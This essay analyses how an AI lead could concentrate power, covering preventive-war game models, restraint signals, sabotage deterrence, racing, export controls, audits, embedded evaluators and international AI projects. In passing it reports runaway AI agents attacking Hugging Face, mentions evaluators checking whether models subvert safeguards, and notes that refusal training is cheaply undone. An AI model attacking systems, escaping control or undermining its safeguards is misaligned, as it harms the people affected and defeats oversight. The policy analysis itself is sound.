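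Suppose a leader and a follower divide an income of 100 in each of two periods. Either can start a war instead. The winner then takes all the income from that point on, but the war destroys a fifth of it. The follower has a 70% chance of winning now. Before the second period, the leader will finish its AI-designed weapons, and the follower's chance will fall to 5%.

If the follower attacks now, it can expect 70% of 160, which is 112. If it waits, the leader could give it the entire 100 in the first period. But in the second period the leader would need to offer only 4, because the follower could expect only 5% of 80 from fighting then. Waiting is worth at most 104, so the follower attacks. The war leaves the leader with an expected 48. Both would have done better if the leader had given up the first 100 and then 30 of the second period's 80, but the follower knows that the leader would have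 no reason to hand over the 30.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 40%, it could count on 32 in the second period, and the leader could keep the peace by giving it 80 in the first. A longer future makes war more tempting, so a lead that looks permanent is more dangerous than one that rivals expect to overcome. With ten periods instead of two, and the original fall to 5%, the follower could expect 560 by attacking and at most 136 by waiting.

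Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over even without AI.

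### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals. They propose a policy of restraint, which means not "trampling" other countries by exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They don't claim that restraint is the best policy, but they argue that it would serve American interests by making a destructive war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win.

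One obstacle is the "power shift problem". A government's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, because today other states can punish it. Financial penalties also become less effective, since one that looks enormous now might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Another obstacle is the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" is a trait that other players cannot observe, here how much the leader wants to dominate. In most models, this trait is fixed, but in practice it can change when an election replaces the government, and people may become more aggressive as domination becomes more achievable.

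Suppose the follower trusts the leading state's present government completely but sees a chance p that a later one will be aggressive. If a preventive war would do the follower harm c, and being dominated would do it harm V, it should wait only if p is no more than c/V. With c = 10 and V = 100, it can tolerate a 10% chance. If each of the next four elections had a 5% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the total risk would be about 19%, and the follower would attack.

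Under the same formula, partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack, because real rivals are uncertain about much more than the leader's intentions. A follower might see a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk would be 12%, so the follower would attack. If restraint measures halved the 80% to 40%, the risk would fall to 6% and the follower would wait. The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than 10, so a rival facing a nuclear-armed leader might tolerate a much higher risk.

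### Why an aggressive leader would send the same signals

Governments often try to prove their intentions with costly signals, which are meant to be actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest test four kinds in a simple game. The leader sends its signal, and the follower decides whether to attack. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against the follower. A restrained leader would gain nothing by doing so.

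In the table, an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling the follower. Each cell gives the leader's final result if it tramples, then its result if it holds back.

| Signal | Who bears the cost | Signal costs 30 | Signal costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Only a leader that breaks it | 70 or 0 | −20 or 0 |
| Sunk cost | Every leader, immediately | 70 or −30 | −20 or −120 |
| Instalment cost | Every leader, later | 70 or −30 | −20 or −120 |
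| Recoverable cost | Every leader at first, but one that holds back gets it returned | 70 or 0 | −20 or 0 |

A sunk cost, such as building a military base abroad, never changes what the leader wants to do afterwards. Trampling is worth 100 more than holding back in both columns. Paying the cost also doesn't reveal whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. If a preventive war would leave the leader 10 worse off, a restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid one. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100. Instalment costs, such as the base's upkeep, fail for the same reason.

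A public promise can change the leader's choice, but only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by dominating other countries. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country profited. Other governments might want to punish the leader but no longer be able to. The leader would still lose something by ruining its reputation, since the United States might prefer outgrowing its rivals peacefully to ruling them as a tyrant. Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be enough to make the leader keep its promise.

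Recoverable costs, also called reducible costs, work better because the leader stands to lose real assets and nobody has to be willing to punish it. But they don't show whether the leader is aggressive, since an aggressive leader would also put up the assets. If the stake is at least 100, both types of leader hold back, so the follower no longer needs to know which one it faces. If the stake is smaller, an aggressive leader forfeits it and tramples the follower anyway.

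In one odd case, the follower can tell the two types of leader apart. If the aggressive leader fears being overtaken so much that it would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, only the restrained leader makes the promise. The follower then knows that a leader who makes no promise is aggressive, and goes to war with it.

### Making domination impossible

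A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible. If it worked, the leader's intentions and potential gains would no longer matter, so it would solve both the power shift and the type shift problems. For example, the leader could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that always refuse to.

Developers cannot yet make refusals fully reliable. Removing the ability to engineer weapons is also hard, because a system that is good at engineering in general will probably be good at engineering weapons. An AI system could also help with innocent-looking research that later produces a weapon that works without AI. Each system would also have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for fixing AI systems' rules across generations could make bad rules permanent too.

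Rivals would have to believe that every AI system they knew about was safe and that the leader had no others. Nuclear inspectors have had an easier task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system would do in a war, and methods for examining its internal workings are not mature enough to convince experts on both sides. Looking for secret systems might require tracking most of a country's computing power, and rivals could learn how to build better AI by inspecting the leader's systems closely.

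### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since no single one is likely to be enough. Diplomacy is the easiest to start. Through regular meetings, rivals could learn whether American aims were changing, and the United States could learn whether anyone was considering an attack. But private assurances are easy to give, and nobody can verify what a future government will want.

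The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they publish for their models. The United States has already accepted that principle in the UN Charter. Rivals could read the rules but could not tell whether the armed forces were using a different version. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A public procedure for changing the rules, with audits whenever someone removed a rule, would make it harder to change them secretly.

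Chips with built-in limits could enforce some restrictions more firmly than training can. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict what their owner could run, but the technology may need several more years of development. Rivals would then have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the leader had no unrestricted ones elsewhere. A limit on weapons research would also need a way to distinguish it from ordinary science.

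Changes to institutions could make a surprise attack harder to order. A president could appoint officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The Pentagon can give its most secret programmes "waived" status, which lets it tell only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees about them. It could stop doing this for AI-derived weapons, but rivals might take the change as evidence that those weapons were coming.

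Congress could demand a say before any first strike, nuclear or not. The law would need careful wording, because a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an automated attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Rivals could read the law but would have little way to tell whether officials in a secret programme were obeying it, and a later Congress could repeal it.

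### Hostage chips and locked weapons

Patell and Guest also consider three speculative measures that no government seems close to accepting. The first is escrow, in which a neutral party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the leader keeps its promise. However, the leader could wait until it gets the assets back and attack the next day. To avoid this, they suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely while the United States uses them remotely, so that the host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone.

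The stake would have to grow with the leader's economy. Assets worth a tenth of a year's output would be worth only a hundredth after output had grown tenfold. The host would need to know that an attack had begun before the leader could seize the chips back. Rivals would also have to verify that the leader couldn't manage without the chips.

"Active shields" are weapons that the leader owns but cannot use to strike first. For example, a missile might work only after an enemy attack, or switch itself off on entering a particular country's airspace. The airspace rule is easier to enforce, because the missile only has to detect its own location. To recognise an attack, it would need sensors that neither side could fool, since its owner might fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Rivals would have to inspect the weapons and make sure that the leader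 had few other weapons.

Another option is to give other countries their own defences. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers favour developing technology that helps defenders, but they think more research is needed to establish whether anyone can shift the balance towards defence this way. The recipients would also have to check that the leader had not built in a hidden way to switch the defences off.

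With automatic degradation, a first strike by the leader would trigger damage to its own assets, such as a power cut to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An enemy that faked evidence of a first strike could disable the leader's defences, so the leader would want an override, which would also let it escape the punishment. Rivals would have to verify that the trigger worked and that the leader was not building new systems without one.

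### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that would work without the trust that restraint tries to build. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tried to achieve AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have less reason to try. Rivals could use cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a state from getting the weapon in the first place.

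Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival gain an unbeatable lead. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja take distrust between states for granted and ignore the possibility that restraint could reduce it.

Critics also question whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over activity that looked harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) take the threat more seriously because they think a country cannot currently prevent a well-resourced rival from halting work at a data centre. But a project might still continue if it had copies of its models elsewhere.

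Timing may be a bigger difficulty. Automated research could take place in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so a rival might not know when to act. In the earlier example, where each doubling took half as long as the one before, the leader's AI technology went from 4 to 16 times its starting level in six weeks. A rival that spent two months confirming what was happening and agreeing on a response would be too late. To avoid this, a rival might act on much weaker evidence.

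Sabotage that does little harm to the state carrying it out would make that more likely. With V = 100, a state that would lose 10 by taking preventive action waits until the danger passes 10%, but if it would lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack, it acts at 2%. Frequent minor sabotage could still be better than one large war if each side could tell it apart from the start of an invasion. Otherwise, the state would also have to count the risk of escalation.

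### The case against racing

Advocates of a race argue that a country should reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at nearly every mental task, before its rivals do. Leopold Aschenbrenner also thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to make AGI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety instead of pressing ahead.

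Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, advocates of racing would put each country's score at 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1, because a race would leave less time for safety research and diplomacy and make nuclear war more likely. A country whose rival is certain to race would still do better by racing, since it would score 1 instead of 0.

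But a country's choice affects what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real payoffs illustrates the effect. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the country races and a 30% chance if it doesn't. On average, holding back is worth 2.1, while racing is worth 2.2 if a mutual race gives each side 2, or 1.3 if it gives each side 1.

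In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. Suppose being first is worth 50, and whoever deploys the AI creates a 10% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 to each country. A country can expect −50 if it deploys first and −100 if its rival does. If the disaster were ten times worse, the figures would be −950 and −1,000. Going first is still better by 50, because the risk of disaster is the same whoever deploys.

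This result depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same risk. If holding back gave both sides time to make the AI safer, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan discusses an earlier model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, which begins before either side has committed to racing. In that model, both sides can keep holding back if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

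Tan suggests making the deployer liable for disasters or sharing the prize. If each country received 25 no matter who won, neither would gain by going first. Either approach might work between companies under one government, but no court could collect damages from a state that had just gained a decisive advantage. A state's promise to share its winnings would be as hard to believe as a promise not to dominate anyone.

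It therefore matters whether the race has started. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and say most talk of a race comes from Americans, including technology companies that would benefit from one. But public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret programme would have good reason to appear relaxed.

### Export controls

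US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China can make it harder for China's armed forces to train and run powerful AI. These limits are a security measure, but they are also tight holding, because they keep the means of automated research with the United States and its allies.

Controls that widen a lead can increase the danger of preventive war. In the example based on Powell's argument, the leader can offer enough to prevent war if the follower's future chance of winning is 40%, but not if it is 5%. Export controls that lowered that chance from 40% to 5% could turn a rivalry into a war. If controls also stopped China from buying the most advanced chips made in Taiwan, a war that halted their production would harm China less and could harm the United States more.

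The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the country has not consistently tried to win a race. Selling chips makes a sudden shift in power less likely but may also strengthen an authoritarian government's army and police. Chips with built-in limits might reduce this problem if the buyer could be confident that the seller could not disable them during a crisis.

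### Talks between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned another exchange by November.

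An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If runaway AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, especially if the American government shared evidence that China could check.

Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what either country may build. They resemble the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risks through openness and cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures may suit AI better than formal arms control for now, partly because the technology could change while negotiators are still discussing it. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail. This research would improve the chance that the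 first country to build superintelligence could control it, but that country could still use it against the other.

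## What if the holder is a company or an international body?

Private companies run most of the leading AI research today. No international body runs any, though some writers think one should take it over. Neither type of organization has an army, so each would need another source of power. A company could get power from customers who cannot do without its services, and an international body could get it from the governments that created it.

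### How a company could gain leverage

A company with a research lead would start with serious weaknesses, because it would depend on courts to enforce its contracts, on other firms for chips and electricity, and on police to protect its data centres. To outgrow the world economy, it would need factories that multiplied extremely fast or a monopoly that lasted for years. But it could gain power over its customers much sooner by becoming hard to replace.

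Suppose one company's AI runs a country's tax office, hospitals and banks, and a shutdown would cost the country $5 billion a week. If switching to another supplier took 40 weeks, the company could threaten the country with a loss of $200 billion. If the switch took two weeks, the loss would be only $10 billion. The company might never have to make the threat, because ministers who knew the cost might quietly drop a new tax or a merger investigation.

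Armies already depend on private services, so a businessman can sometimes decide what an army is able to do. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He said he feared escalating the war, and he may have been right.

A company that carried out a threat against a customer would lose revenue and frighten its other customers. Its own government could also send police to its data centres. Foreign governments would be easier to coerce because they could not do this. A company might therefore gain power over several foreign countries while still obeying the law at home, and its own government might be glad to use that power.

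### Why the host government might take over

A government that saw a company becoming this powerful might seize it, out of fear or to get the AI for itself. The law could slow the government down. When President Truman seized most American steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power. Congress could, however, give a president the power to seize an AI company.

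The government could also gain a lot of control without owning anything. Newsday reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this order and a security memorandum issued four days later as a move towards a more "custodial" attitude to AI firms. In September, a coalition urged Trump to make the details public and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

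At the recent pace of progress, a one-month head start would give only about a 20% advantage in effective compute. If AI technology doubled every half month, the advantage would be a factor of four.

A government that seized the company would end the company's threat to it, but it would then hold the strongest AI along with an army, a police force and the power to tax. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British government took over the East India Company's territories and troops, and Indians still could not vote out their rulers.

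People outside the company and the government are safer while the two stay separate, because the company can refuse to build a weapon for the government and the government can stop the company from building one for itself.

### Antitrust

Antitrust law is the main existing tool against private economic power. Courts can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or break up a firm, so they could stop a leading AI company from buying its rivals or reserving the supply of chips for itself. But American law does not forbid a monopoly that a firm won by making a better product, and automated research might produce such a monopoly.

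Antitrust cases also take years. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company did not split up until 1984. The government's case against Google's search monopoly began in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. At the recent rate, effective compute would double about sixteen times during a case as long as Google's.

Safety rules can reduce competition if only the largest firms can afford to follow them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, not for how much power they have.

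### Audits and access for regulators

Most other outside checks on AI companies are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. They can still make a power grab harder to hide, because they let more people see what a company is doing.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. It sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems, and tell those who use it every month what has happened to their report.

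The audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the framework has to cover mass casualties or property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. It probably wouldn't have to cover a company that kept full control of its AI and used it to make a government dependent. The anonymous reporting channel may therefore do more than the audits to guard against concentrated power.

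The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

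Systemic risk under the Act can include harm to society as a whole, so the Commission might be able to argue that some threats from concentrated power qualify. But the accompanying code of practice focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act exempts purely military AI and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. An American company could keep its best research system at home and sell Europeans an older one.

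The American federal government relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Baker Botts finds that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and no single way to test models.

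Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies promised to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first review by the board committee by then. The committee could become a modest check on a chief executive, but each company designates its own, and the committee's job is to review safety controls, not to limit the company's power.

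### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. In October it gave six people from METR offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

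Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

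Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

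The approved list would be a particular problem during a power grab. An engineer who had seen a secret version of a model that obeyed only the chief executive could not tell Apollo about it without the company finding out. Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers, so a model that helped its developer take over a government would pass. METR's wider access at Anthropic offers more protection, because METR's staff might notice such a plan and Anthropic cannot fire them, though it could end their access.

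A court can demand evidence that a company would not show to outsiders it invites in. California sued OpenAI in November. The state attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case concerns safety, but documents released in court might also reveal who at the company makes the important decisions.

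Stronger federal rules are possible. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the government's new Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports. The force was created on 4 October and must make recommendations within 120 days. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's summary, independent testers would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

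Tests of whether a system can automate research would give the public some warning of a growing lead. But the agency would need power over the system's internal use as well as its release. If it could only block release, a rule meant to prevent misuse could leave the company and the government as the only ones with the system.

### The case for an international body

National regulators cannot control research in other countries, but an international body might. The best-known argument for giving such a body strong powers is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

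According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world with little ability to stop crimes before they happen, little global governance, and people with very different motives. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

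One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and an electric current. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Stopping all of them might require extremely intrusive policing. Another example is a technology that makes it look safe to strike first. AI that could find every missile submarine might do this. States could avoid that danger by agreeing to an authority that could stop any of them from attacking. Automated research would strengthen the case for such an authority if it produced new technologies faster than governments could respond.

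Under some proposals, the authority would do the research itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work. Without rivals, the consortium could take time over safety, and no member would have to fear that another was about to get a decisive lead.

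The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first and refused to lose its veto. A country with a lead in AI and its rivals would probably also disagree about who should make the first concession.

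### A body that nobody can remove

An international body that could stop all rivals would need inspectors to find hidden data centres anywhere in the world and weapons to close them over their owners' objections. It could use both against people who wanted to replace it. The economist Robin Hanson worries that stronger global governance would create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. The journalist Kelsey Piper, writing about Bostrom's hypothesis, says that universal surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising legitimate conduct.

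An international body that governments had joined freely could become a coercive singleton without gaining any new powers, if it used force to stop them from leaving. Supporters of such a body therefore need limits on its power that would still work after it became stronger than any of its members.

### Splitting the keys and the computers

One such limit is to prevent any member from running the AI alone. The project could encrypt the model's weights and split the key among five governments, so that any three could unlock the model but two could not. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The hard part is choosing how many governments to require, because a government in the wrong hands could either misuse its part of the key or withhold it. The table assumes that each government has an independent 10% chance of being in the wrong hands.

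| Governments needed to unlock the model | Chance that bad governments can unlock it | Chance that they can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If the AI is mainly a danger, it makes sense to require four or five governments to agree. If the world relies on it to stop other dangers, it is risky to let one or two governments switch it off. Real governments also influence one another, so three allies could go bad together much more often than the table implies.

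The key protects the weights only while they are locked. Once the model is running, whoever controls the building might copy it, so the location of the computers matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If one member hosted 60% of a joint project's computing power and left with a copy of the model, it would have 1.5 times as much computing power as all the others together. If five members hosted 20% each, a member that left would have only a quarter as much as the others together.

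### Votes, mandates and ways out

Voting rules can make some decisions harder than others. A joint project might let any two members pause its work but require four fifths of them to approve a new weapon or a wider mandate. These rules would protect a minority of members if the majority turned on them, but they would also make the project slower to act against an outside rival.

Members of an international body can sometimes renegotiate their shares of the vote. When governments created Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, in 1964, the American member had about 61% of the votes. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. The Americans had most of the technology at first, but they still needed other countries to use the satellites. A member with automated research might need the others much less, and might refuse to give up its majority.

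A narrow mandate would let the body do only certain things, such as inspect data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no army, so few people fear that it will try to dominate the world. It also could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and testing a bomb four years later. A body that does its own AI research would be stronger, but its mandate would be harder to keep narrow, because the same engineering skills can be used to build weapons. Governments could reduce the danger by having one organisation inspect and another do research, and by leaving enforcement to the member states.

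An expiry date would end the body's powers after a set period, such as five years, unless most members voted to renew them. If members did nothing, the body would lose its powers rather than keep them. But a dominant body could ignore the date unless something it needed stopped working. For example, its chips might need new permission from several governments every month to keep running. An approaching expiry date could also restart the race, since every member would want to be ahead when the project ended.

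A right to leave raises a similar problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country that left an AI project with a copy of the model could become a rival, but one that left with nothing and still had to obey a worldwide ban on building its own would gain little by leaving. A compromise would be to let the country keep its computers and a version of the model with strong defensive abilities. That would help only if the project could build such a version and the country could check that the model had no hidden loyalty to the project.

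These limits work better together. Members who host their own share of the project's computers can enforce an expiry date by switching those computers off. Without that physical control, votes and expiry dates work only if the people and AI systems running the project are willing to obey them.

### One project or several

Merging competing projects into one ends the race between them, but it also removes the rivals that might restrain the project that remains. Suppose five competing projects each have an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the chance of at least one disaster about 18%. If a single project that was not racing had a 2% chance, merging the five would greatly reduce the risk of an accident. But it would be a bad trade if the merged project was much more likely to dominate everyone and its rule was as bad as the disasters it prevented.

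Merging would also create a larger lead than any of the projects had before. If three equally large companies pooled their chips, the merged project would have three times the computing power of each. A single project could spend more on security and would give spies fewer targets, though a successful thief would get the best AI in the world. If many states ran the project jointly, some of its staff might be spies.

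Several projects restrain one another only if they are really separate. Having three companies in one country mainly guards against a company becoming the holder, because a threat to cut off a service is weaker when customers have a choice. But their government could seize all three in a week. Spreading projects across countries mainly guards against a state becoming the holder, because it is harder for one government to seize them all, but it also makes governments more likely to fear one another and race.

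### Open models

Open models spread access furthest. A ministry that could move its work to an open model would have much less to fear from its supplier. Small countries could also use open models to check advice from a stronger power's AI.

However, a developer cannot recall an open model after someone discovers that it can help design a pathogen, and users can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. If a model gave ordinary people the kind of destructive ability Bostrom describes, the 8,000 people willing to use that ability could all download the model. Open models would then reduce the risk of domination but make a different catastrophe more likely. They might also lead frightened governments to accept the kind of worldwide policing that a singleton could use.

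Developers could delay releasing their models and use the time to fix software flaws and prepare other defences. But if research sped up, a delay that is harmless today could give a developer a dangerous lead, and shortening the delay would leave less time for those defences.

Open models are also of little use to people without computers to run them. If one company owned most of the world's chips, it could run far more copies of an open model than anyone else. Access to chips and electricity would then matter more for the balance of power than access to the model.
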